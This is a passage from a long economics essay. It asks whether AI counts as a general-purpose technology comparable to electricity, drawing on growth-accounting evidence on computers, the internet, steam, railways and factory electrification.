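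Prices to customers have fallen much faster. The White House's chapter reports that the price of a token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the model. That range is too wide to be much help in forecasting. The fall in token prices also exaggerates how much cheaper an answer has become, because newer models often reason at length before replying and so use many more tokens. Even after a generous allowance for this, AI comfortably meets the criterion of continual improvement.

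### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare AI with three inventions that affected productivity in different ways. The light bulb gave a one-off gain. The dynamo, their example of a general-purpose technology, led to a series of other inventions. The microscope was a method of invention, because it made research more productive.

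If a light bulb raises output per hour by 5% and takes ten years to spread, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth for those ten years and nothing afterward. A dynamo prompts further inventions. If one of the same size arrives every five years and each also takes ten years to spread, two are always spreading, and annual growth is about one percentage point higher for as long as they keep coming. A microscope makes new inventions arrive more often, including ones unrelated to microscopes.

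Call-centre staff with an AI assistant became 14% more productive in one study, and programmers with an AI tool finished a task 56% faster in another. These gains don't show that AI is a general-purpose technology, because a technology with a single use, such as the light bulb, can also make people more productive at particular tasks. Showing that AI is general-purpose, like the dynamo, would require evidence that it leads to new products and new ways of working.

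Baily and colleagues list quite a few inventions that build on AI, including ChatGPT's conversational interface, programming assistants, Nvidia's kit for adding AI to robots, and agents that book medical appointments and submit insurance claims. Much of this list comes from technology companies, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criterion concerns invention by the *users* of a technology. ChatGPT is closer to an improvement in the technology itself, like a better motor, than to something its users invented, like a new machine tool. The medical agents are a better example, as are factory systems that use AI to predict when machines will break down, but examples do not show how common such inventions are or how much they are worth.

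Bresnahan observed in 2024 that firms had mostly adopted AI where it required the least reinvention, particularly in companies that had been digital from the start. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) offers some contrary evidence. In its survey of American executives, the gains from AI seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This pattern, if it holds up, is what one would expect of a general-purpose technology like the dynamo. However, the finding relies on executives' accounts of their own companies, and measured gains in the same survey lagged behind the gains executives perceived.

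Patents are limited evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology. An index of AI-related patents issued in the United States began to rise in 2018 and has stayed 50% above its earlier level since 2019. Baily and colleagues link this rise to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. But a patent usually takes about two years to go from application to approval, so inventors must have applied for many of those early patents before the transformer was published. The index also stopped rising several years before ChatGPT appeared. Because it counts patents for AI itself, it is evidence of invention by the technology's makers more than by its users.

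A 2018 study by Klinger and colleagues found that deep learning, the technique that underlies modern AI, had grown quickly and spread into new research fields, where it was having an impact. This supports the idea that AI drives scientific research, but it falls far short of showing that hospitals or builders have invented anything with it. A lack of patents would not show that they haven't, since patents also understated the importance of electricity.

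### AI as a method of invention

In comparing generative AI to the microscope, Baily and colleagues describe how researchers use it to observe, analyse, organise and communicate. It can repair flawed telescope images, run simulated versions of physical experiments and draft grant applications. They leave open whether the drafting saves time once someone has checked the result. The repaired images also need care, because a model fills gaps with what is plausible given its training data and may miss the unexpected features that scientists are often looking for.

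Baily and colleagues' figures on how much researchers use AI are only suggestive. In Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models, scientists account for a disproportionately large share of use, nearly as large relative to their numbers as programmers' share. But Bick and colleagues warn that studies of chat records tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. Baily and colleagues also counted public companies that mentioned AI within ten words of a term such as "research" or "discover" on conference calls. The count jumped to about 60 a quarter in 2023, which is small given that several thousand companies are listed on American exchanges.

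One result from 2026 is more persuasive than any of these counts. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether their solutions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that speeds in the fluid can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Carollo and colleagues cite the solution as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

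Baily and colleagues asked whether generative AI understands the structure behind its data or relies on a "bag of heuristics", which would limit its use in basic science. Whoever deserves the credit for the method, it is hard to see how a collection of shortcuts could have produced this proof. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof quickly. A drug still has to go through trials in patients, however quickly a model proposes it. The proof is also unlikely to help engineers design better equipment. AI is clearly a method of invention in mathematics, but whether it is one for the economy depends on its results in fields where testing an idea takes much longer than having it.

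In 2025, Baily and colleagues wrote that they "show" that generative AI has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. In the more cautious 2026 version, they find "suggestive evidence" that it is both. The newer wording seems about right for the evidence they had, most of which predates the mathematical results.

### More activity, not as many results

Software is an obvious place to look for AI's effect on output, because programmers use AI heavily and leave detailed records of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests the extra changes were not junk. But developers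 told to double their output can raise the count partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the count doesn't measure whether customers got anything more.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of their work.

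A gap of this size is not very surprising. Suppose, to use invented but reasonable numbers, that writing code is 36% of the work in a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while planning, reviewing and testing take as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, which allows 30% more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. To get more than that, companies would have to change how they plan, review and test, which is the kind of complementary investment that general-purpose technologies need according to the theory.

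*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for a European business lobby, found that labour productivity rose together with AI adoption between 2021 and 2025. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, which are mostly older kinds of AI. It doesn't establish which caused which, since businesses that are doing well can better afford to experiment.

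Firms' survey answers about AI's effect on productivity depend heavily on what "productivity" means. In New Zealand, 52% of businesses used AI in 2026, and almost 60% of those said it had increased worker productivity, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, which asked about sales per employee, 89% of executives reported no effect over the previous three years. Nearly 90% of the New Zealand firms that used AI had not changed their employment, and a firm with the same number of staff has higher sales per employee only if it sells more. The two sets of answers could both be accurate if AI helps people finish their work sooner but firms have not yet found a profitable use for the time saved.

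Workers' own estimates suggest that there is a good deal of such time. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of work hours that generative AI saved rose from 1.6% in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If all of that increase had turned into extra output, it would have added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, which economists would probably notice. But the estimate may be too high. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the survey asked people how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. That is difficult to guess, and nobody may have bothered to do some of the work without AI.

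Economists disagree about whether any of this has reached the national figures. Carollo and colleagues see little sign of it, because the pickup in productivity mostly came too early for AI to have caused it. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data persuaded him that gains from AI were starting to appear. The revision shows that productivity grew faster than statisticians had thought, but it doesn't show why, and the timing supports Carollo and colleagues' view. The White House's economists make a weaker argument, suggesting that the boost to GDP from AI investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's economic effect. But building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre never does anything useful, so the spending cannot count as a gain from using AI.

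### Making the delay argument testable

Sceptics argue that AI speeds up tasks without making the economy much more productive. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee in June that gains on individual tasks do not automatically become measurable gains for firms, and that quality can suffer when people rely on AI for things it does badly. Proponents usually reply by citing the J-curve and the decades that computers took to raise productivity. But a disappointing technology would look the same at this stage, so proponents need to make a prediction that could turn out to be false.

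If AI's gains are delayed because firms must first reorganise, firms that do so should pull ahead of those that merely buy subscriptions. The Census Bureau has begun asking businesses about AI-related training, changes to workflow and new technology investments, so economists should eventually be able to compare firms that use AI equally but have reorganised to different degrees. They would need several years of data, and they would have to account for well-managed firms being more likely to reorganise. If the reorganised firms did no better, the need to reorganise would not explain the delay.

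The gap between coding and releases should also close as software companies find faster ways to review and test what AI writes. If coding activity keeps rising but releases don't, the bottleneck is something reorganisation can't fix, such as a shortage of software that people want.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years, and those in the US expected 2.25%. If most of them still report no effect when that period ends, around the end of 2028, it would be harder to argue that firms only needed a little more time. A Federal Reserve note (2026) proposes tracking a wider set of indicators to see whether AI's effects spread from investment to the labour market and productivity.

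National productivity growth alone is a poor test of whether AI is a general-purpose technology, because AI could be raising productivity substantially even if the overall growth rate doesn't increase. Baily and colleagues warn that the contribution of earlier digital technology, including older forms of machine learning, may be fading. If so, generative AI might have to contribute a good deal just to keep growth at its current rate.

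How much people use AI at work may be the most useful thing to watch. They now use it in 6.3% of work hours and save 2.2% of all work hours, which is about a third of the time they spend using it. At that rate, they would have to use AI in nearly 30% of their hours to save a tenth of all work time. Both sides should therefore expect a small effect on the whole economy at current levels of use. If AI assists with a fifth or more of work hours for several years, and output per hour in the industries that use it most still follows its old trend, delay will no longer be a good explanation for the lack of faster growth.

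## Whether any such technology appeared between electricity and AI

The internal combustion engine, the computer and the internet might each count as a general-purpose technology that appeared between electricity and AI. It is fairly easy to date when each one spread, but harder to work out how much it added to economic growth. Economists usually attempt this with a method called growth accounting.

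### Growth accounting

The method subtracts from output growth whatever extra labour and capital can explain, and treats the rest as growth in total factor productivity:

total factor productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in hours worked) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, hours worked by 1% and capital by 4%, with two-thirds of income going to workers and one-third to owners of capital. Multiplying each input's growth by its share of income attributes 0.67 percentage points of output growth to labour and 1.33 to capital. The remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity. Reed College's *Case of the Day* calls this remainder the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow. Income shares serve as weights because, in a competitive economy, workers and owners of capital earn roughly what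 their labour and capital add to output.

Economists isolate one technology by separating its equipment from the rest of the capital stock. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) do this for information technology (IT), which they define as computer hardware, software and communication equipment. They credit IT with raising output per hour in two ways, as firms give each worker more of it and as the industries that produce it become more efficient.

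Growth accounting can understate the contribution of a general-purpose technology because it doesn't credit the technology with its users' inventions, which are a large part of what makes it general-purpose. If a retailer redesigns its warehouses around computers and ships more goods with the same staff and equipment, the accounts show higher total factor productivity in retailing but don't connect the gain with computers. Growth accounting can also overstate a technology's contribution. Byrne and colleagues assume that IT earns the same net return as other capital, so a computer system that nobody uses still counts as productive.

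### The internal combustion engine

Economists often class the internal combustion engine as a general-purpose technology. Gottlieb Daimler and Wilhelm Maybach built their engine in 1885, and almost every American family had acquired a car by 1935, according to Hoover's World's *Our Shared Economic Future*. The engine spread across the economy through cars, lorries and aircraft, and made powered flight practical. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) find in *General Purpose Technologies* that the price of motor vehicles fell about tenfold over the twentieth century relative to other consumer prices, roughly as much as the price of electricity did. The engine mattered less in factories, where its share of power rose for a while and then levelled off, while electric motors took over from steam.

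The internal combustion engine's effect on productivity is hard to separate from everything else that was happening. The economist Robert Gordon calculates that American output per hour grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970. He credits this to a group of inventions that includes electricity, the engine, modern chemicals and running water, and there is no separate figure for the engine.

The engine is in any case an awkward counterexample, because it is about as old as commercial electricity. Edison's first large power station opened in New York in 1882, and the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up in 1894. Dating technologies by mass use would make the engine more recent, but also electricity, which reached nearly 70% of American homes only in 1929. Someone who says that AI is the first such technology *since electrification* can reasonably exclude the engine.

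### Computers compared with electricity

Computers clearly came later. A mainframe predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election, and Intel produced the first microprocessor, the 4004, in 1971. In a guest post, Gordon dates the main uses by decade: computerised bank and phone bills in the 1960s, airline reservation systems in the 1970s, and personal computers, cash machines and bar-code scanners in the 1980s.

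Jovanovic and Rousseau compared IT with electricity on wide use, improvement and further invention. They date the start of each era to the year the technology reached a 1% share in the median industry, 1894 for electricity and 1971 for IT.

| | Electricity | Information technology |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the era | 1894 | 1971 |
| End of rapid adoption | About 1929 | Still rising in 2003 |
| Spread across industries | Manufacturing industries adopted it at about the same time | Fast in some industries, not until after 1985 in others |
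| Fall in price relative to consumer prices | About 10-fold | About 10,000-fold |
| Patents per person | Rose | Rose much more |
| Productivity growth early in the era | Slowed | Slowed more |

They conclude that electricity was more pervasive, while IT is well ahead on the other two criteria. The gap in how fast prices fell is even larger than it looks, because the electricity prices cover nearly a century and the computer prices only about forty years. Electricity became about 2% cheaper each year and computers about 21% cheaper. But the price of a kilowatt-hour doesn't capture improvements in motors and appliances, so comparing these rates exaggerates the difference.

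The finding on pervasiveness also needs care, because Jovanovic and Rousseau measure electricity by its share of the power used in factories and IT by its share of all capital. A factory can run entirely on electric motors, but every company needs buildings and furniture as well as computers, so IT's share would be smaller even if every firm relied on it. IT's uneven spread across industries is better evidence that computing was less pervasive than electricity, at least until the 1980s.

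### Why computers were missing from the statistics

In 1987 Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This became known as the Solow paradox. The White House chapter on AI lists three explanations that economists have offered: that the benefits take time, that statisticians fail to measure them, and that computers don't raise productivity.

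A fourth explanation is that computers were too small a part of the capital stock to raise productivity growth much. Computer hardware earned only about 1% of business income between 1974 and 1995. Even if hardware per hour worked grew by 18% a year, it added just 0.01 × 18 = 0.18 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour, which is the figure Byrne and colleagues report. Oliner and Sichel had made the same argument in 1994, using computers' share of the capital stock in 1987.

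The result changes when software, communication equipment and the production of IT are included. The figures below, from Byrne and colleagues, are in percentage points a year for American businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth in output per hour | From using IT | From making IT | IT total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.06 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
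| 2004–2012 | 1.56 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

By this estimate, IT supplied about half of all productivity growth in the period when Solow couldn't see its effect. The effect was hard to see because other sources added so little that total growth was still low.

Commentators have revived the remark for AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said that AI was everywhere except in the incoming economic data (Fortune, 2026), and Bove (2026) drew the same parallel in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*. The precedent is mildly encouraging for AI, since computers did eventually show up in the economic data. But people who use it to excuse AI's slow start are treating the computer as the same kind of technology, which counts against the idea that nothing comparable came before AI.

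### The internet and the boom of 1995 to 2004

The internet grew out of a network that linked its first computers in 1969, and mass use followed the opening of the World Wide Web to the public in 1991. It meets the three criteria fairly easily. Most businesses use it, it has become much faster, and companies have built online shopping, search engines and cloud computing on top of it. It is less clear whether the internet is a separate technology from the computer. Jones, cited earlier, lists semiconductors and the internet separately, but growth accountants usually group them as IT, so there is no independent measure of the internet's contribution.

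The best indirect evidence is the productivity boom that followed. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, calculates that output per hour in the whole American economy grew by 1.38% a year from 1972 to 1996, 2.54% from 1996 to 2004, and 1.33% from 2004 to 2013. He links the revival to email, the web and online commerce.

Estimates of how much IT contributed to the boom vary. In the table above, IT accounts for 0.73 of the 1.50 points by which annual productivity growth rose after 1995, or about half. In an earlier calculation by Oliner and Sichel, which the San Francisco Fed (2001) reproduces, IT accounts for 0.82 of a 1.04-point rise, or nearly four-fifths. That calculation covers only the years up to 1999, when the boom in technology spending was at its height.

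The rest of the rise in Byrne and colleagues' figures comes from total factor productivity outside the IT industries, which contributed 0.90 points a year, up from 0.13. That contribution would include gains from reorganising shops, banks and warehouses around computers, along with gains that had nothing to do with computers. If IT caused all of that increase, it explains almost the entire boom. After 2004 the contribution fell to 0.06 points, so the faster growth didn't last.

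The effect of IT looks larger when measured cumulatively. A 2010 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours technology, implies that IT had raised American GDP by about 14%. The White House chapter that cites this study also includes several forecasts for AI that are well below 14%, such as Goldman Sachs's 7% over ten years.

### Gordon's case against the computer

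Gordon makes the best argument that no technology since electricity has matched it. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) contrasts the five decades of rapid growth after 1920 with the single decade that computing produced. Output per hour grew 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970, fast enough to quadruple in fifty years. It grew 1.75% a year from 1970 to 2006, a rate at which quadrupling would take nearly eighty years, and only 0.97% a year from 2006 to 2016.

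Equipment alone does not explain the difference. In a chart of Gordon's estimates, Finance & Development (2016), the IMF's magazine, attributes the fast growth of 1920 to 1970 mainly to total factor productivity. According to a 2016 article on Gordon's work, total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year in the earlier boom and by 1.03% a year from 1994 to 2004, the best years of the computer age. Its growth then slowed to 0.4% a year.

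Gordon explains this by the breadth of the older inventions. Within a few generations people moved from farms to cities, from cold houses to heated ones, and from horses and sailing ships to the Boeing 707, changes that could happen only once. Computers transformed office work in every industry but did much less for manufacturing, construction, mining, transport, education and health care. His earlier article, *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870*, suggests that the slowdown of the 1970s may have been a return to normal after one big wave of growth.

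The international figures support Gordon too. Computers were available throughout the rich world, yet productivity growth in western Europe fell from 2.73% a year in 1970–1996 to 1.50% in 1996–2006, and it also fell in the richer economies of East Asia. Those who defend computing as a general-purpose technology need to explain these slowdowns, for example by arguing that European firms bought computers without reorganising.

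Contrary to what Gordon found, Jovanovic and Rousseau had predicted that growth in the first half of this century would exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s because IT was improving so fast. Growth in the early years was far below what they predicted.

Gordon's comparison, though, blames computers for the slow growth of 1974 to 1995, which came partly because the gains from older inventions were running out. Computers supplied about half of the growth that remained. He also compares one technology with the combined effect of electricity, engines, chemicals, sanitation, better education and ordinary investment, which together produced the 2.82% a year. Electricity alone could have added less than the 1.5 points a year that IT added at its peak, although its contribution probably lasted much longer.

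### Did statisticians miss the digital economy?

The most common reply to Gordon is that official figures leave out much of what computing produces. A free search engine or video adds little to GDP, however much people value it. Prices are also hard to measure. Byrne and colleagues found that the official price index for microprocessors had almost stopped falling by 2012, while an index based on the performance of new chips fell 36% a year between 2006 and 2011.

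Gordon has several answers, most of which are convincing. The methods for adjusting prices changed little over the decades, so bad measurement can't easily explain why growth slowed after 1970, recovered after 1996 and slowed again after 2006. He cites 2016 research by Byrne and co-authors, which found that correcting the prices of IT equipment makes the recent slowdown worse by about 0.3 points a year, mainly because America had come to import so much of the equipment. Most estimates of the value of free internet services to consumers are below 0.1 points a year. One plausible method gives 0.6 points, but the price correction offsets half of that.

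GDP also left out much of the value of electric light, washing machines, clean water and city streets without horse manure. If economists count the unmeasured benefits of smartphones, they should count these too, and Gordon reasonably expects the adjustment to be larger for the older inventions.

Accounting for the unmeasured investment described by the J-curve only slightly strengthens the case for computing as a general-purpose technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' correction adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth between 2004 and 2017. Business productivity growth fell by 1.9 points after 2004, from 3.2% to 1.3%, according to CSLS's *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017).

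ITIF (2016) reports an estimate by David Byrne and Carol Corrado that IT added 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2004 to 2014, more than twice the figure in the table above. If so, IT's contribution hardly fell, but nearly everything else in the economy stopped contributing to productivity growth. That may be true, but it is a lot to infer from changes in how economists measure IT.

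Gordon is probably right that computing raised living standards less than the inventions of 1870 to 1970 did, but that doesn't rule it out as a general-purpose technology. When Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the concept, they gave semiconductors and computers as the likely example for our era, and most later writers agree. Gordon himself calls computing the Third Industrial Revolution.

### Is AI part of computing?

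Gordon's views only partly support the idea that AI will succeed where computers fell short. In 2018 he wrote that "AI is nothing new", pointing to automated phone menus and Amazon's book recommendations, and he expected it to replace jobs gradually. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He argued that driverless cars were not ready to replace taxi drivers, but Waymo's now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week. His classification is harder to dismiss. If recommendation systems and chatbots are both computing, AI may be a later stage of a technology already more than half a century old.

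There is a good case for treating AI as a continuation of the computer revolution. AI runs on semiconductors and reaches its users over the internet. The cost of calculations on graphics processors has fallen by about a fifth a year since 2007, almost exactly the rate at which computers got cheaper between 1960 and 2000. Growth accountants would also record AI as hardware and software, as they would a payroll system. In 2013, Byrne and colleagues raised the possibility of a second wave of IT, noting that electrification had also produced a burst of growth, a lull and then another burst. Dourado argues in *The third Industrial Revolution has only just begun* that Gordon judged the computer revolution too early.

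The case for treating AI as a separate technology is that it works differently from earlier software. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, call it a "clear departure" from earlier digital technology because it learns from examples, whereas a conventional program needs exact instructions for each step. They concede that AI shares and builds on the economic features of earlier software, such as being cheap to copy. They all work for Google or its parent company, but Kishtainy, who has no such interest, also thinks AI is likely to be distinct.

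AI's dependence on computers doesn't settle whether it is a separate technology or a late stage of computing. Computers depend on electricity, but people don't describe them as a late stage of electrification. The standard criteria don't settle the question either, because they are for recognising a general-purpose technology, not for deciding where one ends and the next begins.

One reasonable test of whether AI is separate from computing is whether it improves independently of hardware. It largely does, since better algorithms have quickly cut the cost of training, on top of the savings from cheaper chips. This favours treating AI as separate, but not decisively, because software also improved independently of hardware before AI.

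The verdict on "first since electrification" depends on this choice and on whether computing itself qualifies.

| | Computing was general-purpose | Computing fell short |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is separate** | The claim is false, because computing came first | The claim is true if AI itself qualifies |
| **AI is part of computing** | The first such technology since electrification is computing, which arrived decades ago | AI may be what finally makes computing qualify |

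Only the top right-hand cell supports the claim, and it requires a definition strict enough to exclude the computer but not AI.

### Where the claim survives

If "breakthrough" means a new general-purpose technology, AI is not the first in a century, because computers meet the same three criteria and have a longer record on each. A test that AI passes and earlier computers fail, such as doing original intellectual work with little human help, would also exclude electricity. AI would then be the first such technology ever, and the comparison with electrification would no longer apply.

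If "industrial" means "used in industry", the claim is easier to defend. If Gordon is right that computers did little for factories, mines and building sites, AI could be the first technology since electricity and the engine to transform physical production. But it hasn't done so yet, and manufacturers have used robots since 1961. If "industrial" means "dependent on heavy physical plant", the motor vehicle and the internet count against the claim, since motor vehicles needed roads and the internet needed telecom networks.

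The claim is easiest to defend as a forecast that AI will have the largest effects of any technology since electricity. To beat computing on Byrne and colleagues' figures, AI would have to add more than 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth for nine years, or a smaller amount for much longer. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects it to raise total factor productivity by only about 0.55% over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Efficiency gains in making IT added more than that every year during the boom years. Acemoglu's forecast is at the low end, and AI has been advancing quickly, but the evidence so far doesn't point to a boom on the scale of the 1990s. Syverson (2026) finds only a mixed relationship between how much an industry uses AI and how much its productivity growth has picked up.

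Gordon and Brynjolfsson have a bet on part of this question. Brynjolfsson wins if American business productivity outside farming grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The same measure grew by about 3% a year during the computer boom, so Brynjolfsson could win even if AI doesn't match the computer's effect on productivity.

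## What railways, electricity, motor vehicles and computer networks required

The history of computing counts against the claim that AI is the first general-purpose industrial technology in a century. It also casts doubt on whether every such technology needs very large investment in energy, networks and capital, because a personal computer needs little more than a desk and a wall socket. Railways and electricity look more like the current AI buildout. A fair comparison covers the same points for each technology: what people had to build, how long it took, where the energy came from, who owned and paid for the infrastructure, and what users had to change.

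### Steam engines

Sixty years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, steam was still a fairly minor part of the British economy. Crafts reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) that British businesses got about 160,000 horsepower from steam in 1830, the same as from water. Steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles accounted for almost half of all steam power.

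Early steam engines burned too much coal to replace water wheels in most places. For the same work, the engines used before Watt burned 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century burned 2. In a typical Manchester mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

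The owner of a mill or mine could run a steam engine without a shared network, by putting it next to the machinery and burning coal under the boiler. Owners needed coal delivered, but Britain already had canals, and Birmingham and Manchester had become industrial centres by using them. Users didn't have to change much either, because a steam engine could turn the same shafts as a water wheel, and inventors had originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power.

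### Railways

Railways also ran on steam, and their locomotives carried their own coal, but they needed track, bridges and stations before they could operate. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. By the early 1850s, private British companies had built the main routes and about 7,000 miles of track, and the network eventually grew to about 20,000 miles. American railways were mostly private too, although governments granted land to some of them.

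Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. The figures are in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

These estimates use the growth accounting described earlier and measure efficiency gains by the fall in the cost of steam power. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. The saving of £3.90, multiplied by the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910, is £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. Crafts adds another 0.09 for the growing number of engines.

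Steam therefore had its greatest effect about eighty years after Watt's patent. Even then it added less than the 0.68 percentage points a year that Crafts calculates for American information technology between 1974 and 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers seemed to be adding nothing. The comparison slightly favours computers because of how American statisticians measure computer prices. It also leaves out any gains steam made possible in other industries, which Crafts thinks were negligible before 1850 but may have been considerable afterwards. Including them would increase steam's estimated contribution but place its main effect even later.

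The table offers some evidence that infrastructure matters. From 1830 to 1870, most of steam's contribution came from railways, the use that needed a large network. But the railways' contribution then fell to 0.07 points a year, while stationary engines kept adding more.

### How much did railways matter?

*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), by the economic historian Robert Fogel, estimated that moving the same goods without railways in 1890 would have cost the United States only about 2.7% of GDP more. Farmers and merchants could have used rivers, canals and wagons, and they might have dug more canals. Fogel called this extra cost the "social saving" of the railways. Much of it was the value of farmland that would have been too far from navigable water to be worth keeping. Before Fogel's study, American historians had assumed that the country could not have grown as it did without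 railways.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg argue in *Growth Off the Rails* (2024) that Fogel's method leaves out most of the benefit, because it assumes that extra production elsewhere in the economy is worth only what it costs. But in county records from the American census of manufactures, costs averaged about 80% of revenue, which suggests that factories were smaller than they should have been, perhaps because they couldn't borrow enough or faced little competition. If such a factory takes in $100 and spends $80, and a new railway lets it expand by a tenth, it sells $10 more and spends $8 more. The extra $2 is a gain to the economy, separate from any savings on freight.

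Hornbeck and Rotemberg used changes in the whole railway network to estimate how much easier it became for each county to trade with the others. Between 1860 and 1880, manufacturing grew most in the counties where access to trade improved most, mainly because factories bought more materials and hired more people. The factories did not become noticeably more efficient. Without railways but with the same population, the United States would have lost production worth 5.5% of GDP in 1890. Adding Fogel's 2.7% gives 8.2%, about three times his estimate alone.

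Fogel regarded the social saving as an upper limit, since people facing higher freight charges would have found ways to ship less. NYU's *Spotlight*, a profile of Rotemberg, explains that the opposite holds when factories are too small to begin with, because the economy loses more as they cut back further in response to expensive transport.

This reply is persuasive, but it depends on the gap between costs and revenue being real. The calculation uses mortgage rates, which averaged 8%, as the cost of capital, and that may be too low for a risky business. But capital was only about 4% of manufacturing costs, so doubling the rate would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about three points. Costs that the census missed altogether would be a more serious problem.

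Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate of the loss rises to 27% if they assume that fewer people would have moved to the United States without railways. They also assume that the missing immigrants would have been equally well off elsewhere, so this estimate is a poor guide to how much railways improved workers' lives. They calculate that the $8 billion invested in American railways earned society 48% a year. That is $3.8 billion, more than a quarter of what the country produced in 1890, so the calculation appears to rely on the 27% estimate. They also calculate that the railway companies captured only 7% of this return, or about 3.4% a year on the capital invested.

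Fogel was right that a country with rivers and canals could have moved most of its goods without railways. He probably underestimated how much less it would have produced. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that even the extra canals Fogel had in mind would have offset only a small share of the loss.

### Electricity: from one shaft to many motors

The economic historian Paul David first compared the computer with the dynamo, an early electrical generator, around 1990. He returned to the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). He argued that electricity took some forty years to raise productivity because factories had to change almost everything around it, and that computers would probably take a long time for the same reason.

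Before electricity, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel that turned iron or steel shafts. The shafts ran beneath the ceiling for the length of each floor, and leather belts connected them to the machines below. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was running. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports estimates that just keeping the shafts turning took between a third and three-quarters of the power the engine supplied.

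Manufacturers first used electric motors in 1883. As Azhar recounts, most early users replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s, some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 workshops. This arrangement, known as group drive, let a department stop its shaft when it had no work.

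The last step, known as unit drive, was to put a motor on every machine and remove the shafts. This was expensive. Each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest work, so together the motors needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same group. The energy saved could not justify the cost, because fuel or electricity for driving machines made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said the company would have installed electric drive even if the system had used several times as much power.

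Manufacturers wanted better factories. Without overhead shafts, they could arrange machines in the order of the work and move heavy parts with cranes. The roof no longer had to carry the shafts, so they could put up lighter buildings with skylights. They could also extend a factory without stopping production. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

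### From factory generators to central stations

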